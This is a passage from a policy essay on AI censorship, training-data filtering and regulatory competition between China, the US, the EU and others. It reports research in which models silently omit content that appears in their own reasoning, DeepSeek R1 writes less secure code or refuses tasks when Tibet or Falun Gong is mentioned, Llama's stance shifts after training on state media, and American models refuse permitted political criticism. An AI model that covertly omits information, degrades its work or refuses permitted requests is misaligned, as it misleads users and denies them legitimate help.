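The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than that on refusals, because BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate as the American models.

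Some inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way. Other answers left out the main point. One about internet censorship never mentioned the blocking of foreign websites. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This last answer may have been an ordinary error, because language models also invent facts about people no government wants to hide.

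Pan and Xu asked the same questions in Chinese and English to test whether Chinese models avoid these subjects simply because they learned from censored Chinese text. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than where the developer was based. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse at discussing politics.

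ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least often. Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain this, and that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

Censorship can cause a model to leave information out of its answers, which is harder to see than a refusal. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answers. For 12 topics (1.9%), the model returned an error or nothing. For another 72 (about 11%), it reasoned about the topic but gave an answer that contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with any of the 20 control topics, which included global warming and the attack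 on the US Capitol.

By this count, evasive answers were six times as common as blank ones. But a polite apology for not answering also contains none of the key words, so some of the 72 may have been open refusals. When R1 did address a topic, its answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation that had appeared in its reasoning.

Estimates of how often DeepSeek censors itself vary widely. Pan and Xu found a rate of 36%, Qiu and colleagues' two categories add up to 13%, and an article in the journal East Asia Forum, summarised by the Indian news agency IANS, reported that R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of politically sensitive prompts. These studies used different questions and counted different things, and their rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would run into censorship.

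Omissions probably drive away fewer customers than refusals do. A student whose chatbot refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen can ask another chatbot, but a student who gets a fluent, incomplete answer has no reason to look further. For the same reason, omissions may harm users more.

Models from other countries also avoid political subjects. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 answers from 14 models developed in Western countries, China and Russia. The answers were in six languages and responded to requests for information about 2,371 political figures. About 3.3% of the answers were refusals. They also looked for "soft censorship", which they defined as leaving out a good or bad deed that most other models mention. They found restrictions in models from every region, mostly concerning political figures from the developer's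 own country.

This method can't detect an omission that most of the models share. Noels and colleagues also use "censorship" loosely and don't claim that every omission was deliberate. Their results show that no region's models are fully open about politics, but not that American and Chinese restrictions are equivalent. Yaqiu Wang, a free-speech researcher at the University of Chicago, calls that comparison a "false equivalence" in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. She argues that American restrictions are typically meant for safety and are, at least in principle, open to public debate, whereas the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal.

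American developers don't share one political outlook either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how favourably 19 models described prominent people and found significant differences among American models over progressive values. It also found that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home, so developers may be adapting their models' politics to the market.

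### Whether censorship makes a model less capable

In 2023, observers had reason to expect censorship to hold Chinese developers back. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with recorded rather than live demonstrations, and testers soon found that it refused to discuss Tiananmen or human rights in Xinjiang. According to ChinaFile, Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level.

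DeepSeek disproved that prediction in January 2025 with R1, and Chinese models have since stayed within months of the best American ones. DeepSeek did not succeed by easing its censorship. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), an updated R1 was competitive worldwide and was also the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then.

The prediction may have failed partly because Chinese developers can train on English text as well as Chinese. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that the United States has a data advantage because scientific publications and internet text are overwhelmingly in English, but the investor James Wang told ChinaFile that developers in both countries use largely the same data.

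Censored subjects also make up a small part of what people use models for. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan told Truex that Chinese models perform really well in many fields and that most of their tasks have nothing to do with politics. But she said nobody knows how often politics disrupts an apparently unrelated task. She was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong and the chatbot deleted the whole exchange, including the ticket prices and opening times.

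The American security company CrowdStrike tested for this kind of spillover in computer code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave R1 a set of 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail about the customer. Without the detail, 19% of R1's answers contained serious security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

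CrowdStrike sent each task five times, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the original rate. The researchers tried 121 wordings, and a few differences of this size would turn up by chance in that many comparisons. They report statistically significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but don't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 85.

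The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or external filters, so the refusals must have come from the model's parameters.

CrowdStrike doesn't know why the code got worse, but it doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure programs. It suggests that training on the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected unrelated work.

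Even if the effect is real, it would not show up in ordinary benchmarks. Suppose one coding request in 1,000 mentions a subject that raises the rate of serious flaws from 19% to 27.2%. The overall rate would rise only to about 19.01%. The model's average performance could barely change while a Tibetan bank or a Uyghur charity got noticeably worse software.

Spillover may also reach political subjects outside China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a 2026 report in which Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's answers about Estonian security concealed key information and included Chinese propaganda. But CEIAS also describes an investigation of Alibaba's Qwen3, which found that the model followed guidelines to be positive about China but "neutral and objective" about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. Qwen3's political training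 therefore seems to have been fairly narrow.

Limits on permitted topics may also harm the Chinese state. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex about her colleague Eddie Yang's argument that a government needs examples of forbidden posts if it wants AI to detect them, but censorship and self-censorship make such examples scarce. In a crisis, when the government most needs the system, it may fail because people may start saying things that weren't in its examples.

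Complying with the rules also takes time and staff, but the approval process that delayed Ernie Bot no longer keeps many products off the market. According to Pan and Xu, 238 generative AI services completed the required filing in 2024.

### Whether censorship costs customers

The East Asia Forum article argues the opposite of ChinaFile's. As IANS summarises it, China excels at products such as batteries and electric cars, but generative AI is a "social technology" whose value lies in open-ended language, which the Chinese government wants to control. The article calls the resulting burden a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions. It argues that developers abroad may adopt cheap Chinese models, but that most large companies buy from American providers and consumers outside China still overwhelmingly prefer American chatbots.

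The article estimates that people downloaded DeepSeek's app 171 million times in 2025 but only 35 million times in the first half of 2026, which means the monthly rate fell by more than half. DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 probably inflated the first figure, and rival apps have improved since, so these figures can't show how many people left because of censorship.

Government bans are also weak evidence that limits on permitted topics put a model at a disadvantage. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, but ChinaFile attributes such bans largely to worries about national security and about where the company sends users' data. An uncensored Chinese chatbot would raise the same worries.

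ChinaFile's evidence on developers, however, suggests that limits on permitted topics may not drive many customers away. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI were consistently among the ten most used developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in the second half of 2025. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology website VentureBeat, said that businesses mostly need a model to answer questions such as "Where is my order?" A company that wants a customer-service chatbot has little reason to pay more for one that will also discuss Taiwan.

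In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs considered this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They would have had little need to propose restrictions if censorship were already driving customers away.

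Both accounts can be right about different customers. A start-up adapting a model for its own product cares mainly about price and performance, while a newspaper, university or government may care a lot about what the model leaves out. Chinese developers therefore probably lose some customers abroad because of censorship, though no study has measured how many. They lose few at home, because the government has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023 and domestic competitors all follow the same rules.

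Chinese developers have remained competitive while working under far more extensive limits on topics than developers in democracies. This weakens the idea that political freedom will give democracies a technical lead, and also the argument that a democracy has to lift its own limits to keep up.

### How the effects cross borders

If an American company builds on a Chinese open-weight model, its own model may evade the same political questions, but Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that models built this way don't always keep the censorship.

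Unmodified chatbots are a more direct route. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency tested models from ten companies with links to China, and concludes in *Guided Intelligence* that using such chatbots exposes people to more official Chinese narratives, including on religion, culture and international relations. In *The Global Danger of China’s State-Controlled AI Models*, Wang (2026) complains that the debate over Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has been about economic competition and national security, and has largely neglected this effect on public information.

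Chinese state media can also influence models that no Chinese company helped make. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence from public training data to commercial chatbots in six studies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media 3% to 10% of the time. The models had evidently seen such text in training.

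To test how state-scripted news affects a model, the researchers further trained a version of Meta's Llama on 6,400 such items. Its earlier training had included little or no Chinese state media. In nearly 80% of comparisons, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's. The original model also described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 items, its answer described China as democratic.

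The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's answers were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's were 84% of the time. An even split would be 50%. Other differences between Chinese and English text could account for part of this, but the Llama experiment shows that state media alone can push a model in the same direction. The models were also several generations old by the time the study appeared.

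Chinese state media can end up in American developers' training data without China intending it, because they are free to read and widely copied, while many independent newspapers charge for access or block AI crawlers. If a rule lets news publishers opt out, and independent publishers do so but state media don't, the state's version will make up a larger share of the remaining data. Fan and colleagues found that removing news sites barely affected a model's test scores, but those tests didn't measure political slant.

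American models sometimes apply a country's speech restrictions to users outside it. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested this from Australia on ten models, including one from DeepSeek. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump.

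Two of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of these requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem. One refusal, from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, included a note that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although no Chinese law required an American company to refuse an Australian user.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Limits on dangerous topics could make a model less useful than political limits would. Few customers need a candid account of Tiananmen to do their work, but a vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses infect cells, and some of the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Fan and colleagues found that models trained without medical websites were less accurate on biomedical questions, and a developer that filtered biology too broadly could see a similar loss.

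O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training data for documents containing terms associated with biological threats, then used a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text) to decide which of those to remove. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed.

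The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning this material after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, outperforming existing methods that act only in post-training by more than a factor of ten.

A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous fact it never learned if someone supplies the fact in a prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects less as models become better at searching the web and reading scientific papers. The tests measured knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

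Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same year in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Its filter reduced a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by about a third, without significantly harming the model's other abilities. A more aggressive filter removes more dangerous text but also more useful text.

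In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data rather than whole documents, so the rest of a paper with one sensitive passage could stay. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that this method removed as much medical ability as document filtering while harming other abilities less. Filtering also worked better on larger models. On the largest they tested, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing used in training by a factor of 7,000. Even that model was tiny by commercial standards, so the result doesn't settle how filtering would affect a leading model.

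These experiments suggest that a developer can filter out a narrow field such as weapons biology without falling far behind its rivals. Hacking is harder to filter out. A developer could remove some specialised text, but removing the underlying skill of finding faults in software would ruin the model's ability to program.

A filter that barely affects a model's other abilities can still fail to protect anyone if a rival releases an unfiltered open-weight model. Suppose the best model is American and was trained without weapons biology, but an open-weight Chinese model four months behind it was trained with that material. An attacker will download the Chinese model. The American filter has then delayed the attacker's access to that level of ability by four months, and only if the attacker could otherwise have used the American model.

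Even so, filtering training data is more reliable than refusals at keeping a leading model from passing knowledge on to less careful developers. Rivals can learn from the model's answers through distillation, and people sometimes get around its refusals, but nobody can extract knowledge the model never had. Those developers can still get the knowledge from the original papers.

The problem would shrink if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks they probably will. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can monitor users and block dangerous answers, although it may choose not to. But models already released would stay in circulation, and a developer in another country could become the main supplier of open weights.

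Developers of closed models have these other safeguards, so filtering matters most for companies that release open weights, many of which are Chinese. An American law requiring domestic companies to filter their data would not cover the Chinese ones. But Chinese developers would probably find such a filter easy to add, because they already have to screen their training data for forbidden political content. They do this with keyword lists and classifiers, the same basic tools that O'Brien and colleagues used to filter biology content.

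## Whether governments have loosened rules for fear of falling behind

A race to the bottom has occurred only if a government loosened a rule because of foreign competitors and a competitor loosened its own rules in response. Motives are the hardest part to establish, because warning about a rival is persuasive whatever the real reason for a decision, and most decisions to loosen a rule have domestic supporters who would want it even without foreign competition.

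### China's cycle of control

The best-documented loosening happened in China, which Americans usually cite as a reason to loosen their own rules. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle in which leaders ease controls so that companies can grow when they think the country is behind in technology, then tighten them again when they feel strong.

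| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, perhaps ahead | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, a crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on chatbots, a national AI law postponed |
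| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Signs of tightening |

The confidence of 2020 came largely from facial recognition, where Chinese companies dominated the world market. The release of ChatGPT showed that they had fallen behind in a different kind of AI. A month earlier, the United States had also restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models.

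In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that still reflected the crackdown. They would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. No developer could do that, since any large crawl of the web contains falsehoods and language models also generate false statements. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes. Baidu, which had released Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

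The final Interim Measures, published in July, adopted many of these suggestions. They tell developers to take effective steps to improve the quality of training data, which is much easier than guaranteeing that all of it is true. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, signed the Measures second, after the internet regulator and ahead of five other bodies. Carnegie considers this order significant because it partly reflects each agency's influence.

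Beijing dropped a demand that nobody could meet but kept the political requirements, which it cared about most. Chatbots still had to respect core socialist values.

Fear of falling behind explains this well. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." But the government had other reasons to help companies in 2023. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June, and property investment was falling. Carnegie also suggests officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a forbidden post can reach millions. Economic growth and technological confidence rose and fell together until 2025, so we can't tell from the earlier periods which mattered more.

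China's leaders loosened their rules in reaction to an American product and to American restrictions on chips, not because the United States had loosened its own rules. A government can evidently relax its rules for fear of a rival even when it has no difference in rules to complain about.

### China since DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model restored Chinese leaders' confidence in early 2025, but the economy remained weak. Venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. In 2025, Carnegie was unsure whether the leaders' confidence would lead to more control or the weak economy would prevent it.

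After that, China mostly tightened its rules. Rules adopted in March 2025 require companies to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Mondaq's Chinese-language review of the year, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, reports that China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October, and describes a national campaign against misuse of AI. By June 2025, platforms under the direction of Shanghai's internet regulator had removed more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents.

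In April 2026 China's government issued rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, ban emotional manipulation and content that encourages self-harm, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The draft required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment when a service reached a million registered users, according to Picozza's *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement had intensified by October.

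This roughly fits Carnegie's cycle if confidence matters more than the economy. But the EU and California have also adopted labelling requirements, and Mondaq notes that American regulators have investigated companies over chatbots and children. China may have tightened these rules for the same reasons as other governments, whatever its leaders thought about the race.

The cycle also describes the rules on training data less well. Under a national standard in effect since November 2025, Chinese developers are supposed to respect opt-outs, but the copyright regulator plans a fair use system that would make training easier. The government seems willing to relax some limits on training data while tightening control over what users see.

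### American acts on training data

The US government took two steps in 2026 to protect unlicensed AI training in the country, but neither changed the law. In March the White House published legislative recommendations in which it called training on copyrighted material lawful but left the decision to the courts. Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration* reports that the White House also asked Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies, but said that any such law "should not address when or whether such licensing is required". Rights holders could then bargain together without breaking competition law, but developers would have no new duty to bargain with them.

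Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the White House's recommendations shifted the balance towards technology companies. Only rights holders with a lot of money can sue a developer, and they first have to know that it used their work. The White House didn't propose making developers disclose whose work they used.

The Justice Department's September filing seems to have been the government's first intervention in the lawsuits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The warning about foreign adversaries comes early in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), but the department gives other reasons too. It argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, so a duty to pay would reduce competition between developers. It also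 argues that the fees would go disproportionately to "legacy media outlets", simply because those outlets have published so much.

The department says that a duty to pay for licenses would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property. Some advocates, such as Hwang and Levine, go further and argue that the lawsuits threaten the industry's existence. The department takes no position on whether a duty to pay would do that, or on whether paid licensing is feasible.

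The legal argument doesn't depend on competition with rivals such as China. As Sag summarises it, training is so different from the original use of the works that it should generally count as fair use, and courts should judge it separately from any infringing output the model later produces. The New York Times replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work those companies had taken, according to Durkin Richer (2026), in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case*.

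The administration's stated reasons therefore include fear of a rival, along with its reading of copyright law and its evident dislike of subsidising established newspapers. So far it has resisted a stricter rule but has not obtained a looser one, because the court has yet to decide.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed stricter rules. Giella describes the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright holders see a developer's training records to check whether it used their work. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it in 2025, and a representative from each party introduced it in the House in January 2026. Other proposals would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. Congress has passed none of these proposals, but they show that worry about China hasn't united American politicians behind looser copyright.

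### The appeal to the G20

On 2 September, the day after the Justice Department's filing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the argument to ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. He said they should embrace fair use and let AI companies train on creators' work while finding a way to "protect artists". He didn't explain how, according to The Straits Times' *US urges G-20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work*.

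Asking every country to loosen its rules is odd for a government that only wants an edge over its rivals, because such a government gains most by loosening alone, as in the two-state example. It makes more sense for a government whose companies already lead and want to train and sell in every country under the same permissive rule.

The G20 ministers' statement calls copyright protection "essential" and mentions both exceptions to copyright and "prior and express consent", the principle that most authors want. It doesn't adopt fair use, and it leaves each member to settle the question through its own legal processes. An American official could cite it in support of fair use, and a French official in support of permission.

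The ministers moved closer to the American position on regulation in general. In an accompanying document, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they aim to limit new rules to "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address. They also say that governments should consider what would be lost by delaying a technology when they regulate it. But the principles are flexible, and members keep control of their own policies.

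China signed the statement even though it already has many rules specific to AI. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of a separate statement by finance ministers that week because it objected to language about trade imbalances. The most likely reason it accepted the innovation statement is that the text required no change in Chinese law. The signature is not evidence that China is loosening its rules, and China's stricter enforcement in 2026 suggests that it isn't.

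### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU has gone further than the United States in changing its written rules. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. It followed reports on Europe's economic weaknesses by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. According to a recital in the proposal, the changes address the "competitiveness challenge of the Union".

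The part on AI is now law and delays the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

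Competitiveness was an official reason for the delay. The Council called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union", as quoted in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the EU also had practical trouble putting the AI Act into effect. Its data protection authorities supported addressing those difficulties but asked legislators to minimise delays and consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*.

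The same law also made the AI Act stricter in one respect. After a scandal over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, legislators banned AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. They were evidently willing to add a limit on what AI may produce while postponing other duties for the sake of competitiveness.

The part on personal data matters more for training, and it is still a proposal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Developers that train on public posts mostly rely on "legitimate interest". A company must show in each case that it has a defined and lawful interest, that it needs the data for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned don't override it. The Commission proposed a clause stating that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate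 interest.

European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* reports that one compromise in the Council kept the clause in February 2026, another reduced it to an explanatory note in May, and the Irish presidency restored it in September. The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October. Parliament hasn't yet adopted its own. Once it does, the two must agree on a text. In March, the EU's heads of government called for agreement before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

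People disagree about how much the clause would change. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to his group noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, a company's interest would be presumed to override the individual's, even for posts people wrote decades ago. According to European Law Blog, the change would be narrower, because the three-part test would remain and the EU's data protection authorities already accept in principle that legitimate interest can cover AI training. The danger, on this reading, is that legislators would decide in advance part of what a company now has to prove.

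A developer that wants to train on an old forum where people discussed their divorces currently has to justify its interest and then show why that interest outweighs the writers' privacy. If European Law Blog is right, the clause would make the first step easier but leave the second undecided. If noyb is right, the clause would largely settle both steps in the developer's favor.

A second dispute concerns what counts as personal data. According to noyb, governments want to narrow the definition so that user IDs and IP addresses would often fall outside the law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the existing definition and add an article explaining when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are personal. That would depend on who holds the data. A hospital that can match codes to patients would still hold personal data, but an outside company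 with no realistic means of doing so might not. The EU's top court has already ruled similarly, so part of this change would put existing case law into the statute.

The Council's version would make it somewhat easier to train on personal data, and the EU's stated reason for the package is competitiveness. The Commission denies that it intends to weaken protection, but this is probably the clearest case of a democracy moving to loosen a limit on training data for fear of falling behind.

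The change may not help Europe catch up, because the clause would apply equally to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have more money and computing power than European developers. Critics quoted by The Paypers expect much of the benefit to go to companies in the United States or China. No rival government has loosened its privacy law in response, though the US federal government has little privacy law to loosen.

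The EU hasn't loosened its copyright rules in the same way. Copyright owners can still opt out of commercial training, and the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to ask for stricter rules. This may be partly because publishers and record companies can organise to defend copyright more easily than millions of people can to defend their old forum posts.

### Britain, Australia and India

British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. The government wanted to extend this to commercial AI training, with an opt-out for rights holders and a duty on developers to be open about what they used. Stephens reports in *Copyright and AI Training* that only 3% of the 11,520 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation endorsed that option. Respondents chose to take part, so this isn't a measure of public opinion, but it showed the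 government that its proposal had few organised supporters. Rights holders disliked having to opt out, while AI developers preferred a broad exception with no transparency duty.

Britain had as much reason as most countries to fear falling behind, and that fear led the government to propose looser rules. In March 2026, however, it confirmed that it would make no immediate change. Pinsent Masons reports that the government held back because there was no consensus and because it couldn't predict how intervening would affect the market. It plans to gather more evidence.

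Australia refused more firmly to loosen its rules. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, asked for views on a copyright exception for text and data mining. In October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled one out to give Australian creators certainty. Australia has no developer close to the frontier, so it had less to lose from this decision than the United States would from a similar one.

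After several Indian media companies sued OpenAI, India's commerce ministry set up an expert panel on AI training in 2025. In December the panel proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners couldn't refuse, but developers would have to pay royalties through a central body. The proposal is looser than a rule requiring permission and stricter than fair use.

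Both sides object to such licences. Before the panel reported, Stephens wrote in *AI Training and Nurturing Cultural Industries in Asia* that compulsory licensing amounts to a form of expropriation, because the owner loses control over how others use the work. He added that many AI companies also oppose it because they would rather pay nothing.

These three cases suggest that competition does not always override other considerations. In each country, domestic creators blocked a free exception or persuaded officials to require payment for it.

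### Race to the middle or race to the bottom

Sag and Yu survey how copyright law treats AI training in the United States, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom, the EU, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates. They find that these places use different legal methods but are converging on similar results, with developers allowed to train on copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances but not all.

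Sag and Yu attribute the convergence to three forces. The first is a principle common to copyright systems everywhere, that the law protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas or facts. A model that extracts patterns from a novel without reproducing its sentences arguably uses only what copyright does not protect. The second is global competition in AI, so they agree with the pessimists that governments respond to rivals. The third is the race to the middle, the tendency of countries reforming their laws to choose a compromise over either extreme.

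Hong Kong's proposed copyright exception, which Stephens describes, would allow commercial AI training, but only on works the developer had lawfully accessed. Developers would have to keep a public record of the works they used, and copyright owners could opt out. The exception wouldn't apply where a licensing scheme existed.

Stephens views the same trend less favourably. He thinks AI companies are exploiting governments' fear of being left behind, and that this could start a race to the bottom. An opt-out takes some control away from authors, because they have to object before a developer will leave their work alone, though legislators may see it as a compromise.

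He also argues that the fear is misplaced. Singapore has one of the world's broadest exceptions, while neighbouring Malaysia has none. Yet Johor, across the water from Singapore, has attracted heavy investment in data centres because land and power cost less there. This is only one example, and a data centre may run existing models instead of training new ones. Still, the example suggests that copyright law matters less to investors than lobbyists claim.

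Countries that are already permissive can help us tell the two kinds of race apart. We would expect some of them to add limits in a race to the middle, but to remove the few they have in a race to the bottom. The evidence is mixed. Stephens reported in 2024 that Singapore was considering loosening its rule further by letting developers break digital locks to reach training material. In Japan, however, the responsible agency has clarified that the country's copyright exception doesn't cover developers that copy works to reproduce their expression.

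Neither Sag nor Stephens is neutral. Sag helped write a submission to the US Copyright Office arguing that the law should protect most AI training, and Stephens writes in defence of rights holders. They disagree mainly about what counts as a fair starting point. Almost every recent reform is a loosening if the starting point is a rule that requires permission for everything, but most are compromises if it is unrestricted training.

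On copyright, events since the survey fit a race to the middle better than a race to the bottom, though change has been slow. Britain and Australia haven't changed their rules, and India's panel chose a compromise. Sag and Yu warn that American lawsuits, licensing deals and the EU's AI Act could upset the balance. Copyright Alliance's *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals* argues that many of the proposed exceptions already violate the three-step test in copyright treaties, which would be a legal obstacle to going much further.

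### What each account predicts

Several pending decisions should help to show which account is right.

| Decision | In a race to the bottom | In a race to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| The American response if courts reject fair use | Congress permits training without payment and cites China | Congress permits training with payment or an opt-out |
| China's fair use system for training data | Developers owe nothing to owners and may ignore opt-outs | Developers need lawful access and must respect opt-outs |
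| Britain's next copyright proposal | A broad commercial exception with few duties | A limited exception or a licensing scheme |

The order in which governments change their rules will matter as much as the changes themselves. If China adopted a broad exception, American officials cited it to get one of their own, and the EU then dropped its opt-out, that would be a full race to the bottom. If each government instead adopted a different compromise when its own politics favored it, competition would probably have had only a modest influence.

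Sag and Yu's account covers only copyright, not the EU's clause on personal data. A race to the bottom would lead Parliament to accept the Council's text or loosen it further, and companies to turn next to the copyright opt-out. Parliament could instead add real conditions, such as an effective right to object before training begins. The Paypers reports that the largest group in Parliament leans towards looser rules, centre-left members want to keep the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the changes, so the outcome is uncertain.

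Several estimates from 2026 show Chinese models falling further behind American ones. If China's leadership believes them, Carnegie's cycle also implies that it will begin to ease its rules again, probably starting with the burdens on training data and leaving political control until last. Easing while the economy was growing strongly would be good evidence that fear of falling behind was the cause. If the easing came during another slump, as it did in 2023, economic weakness would explain it equally well.
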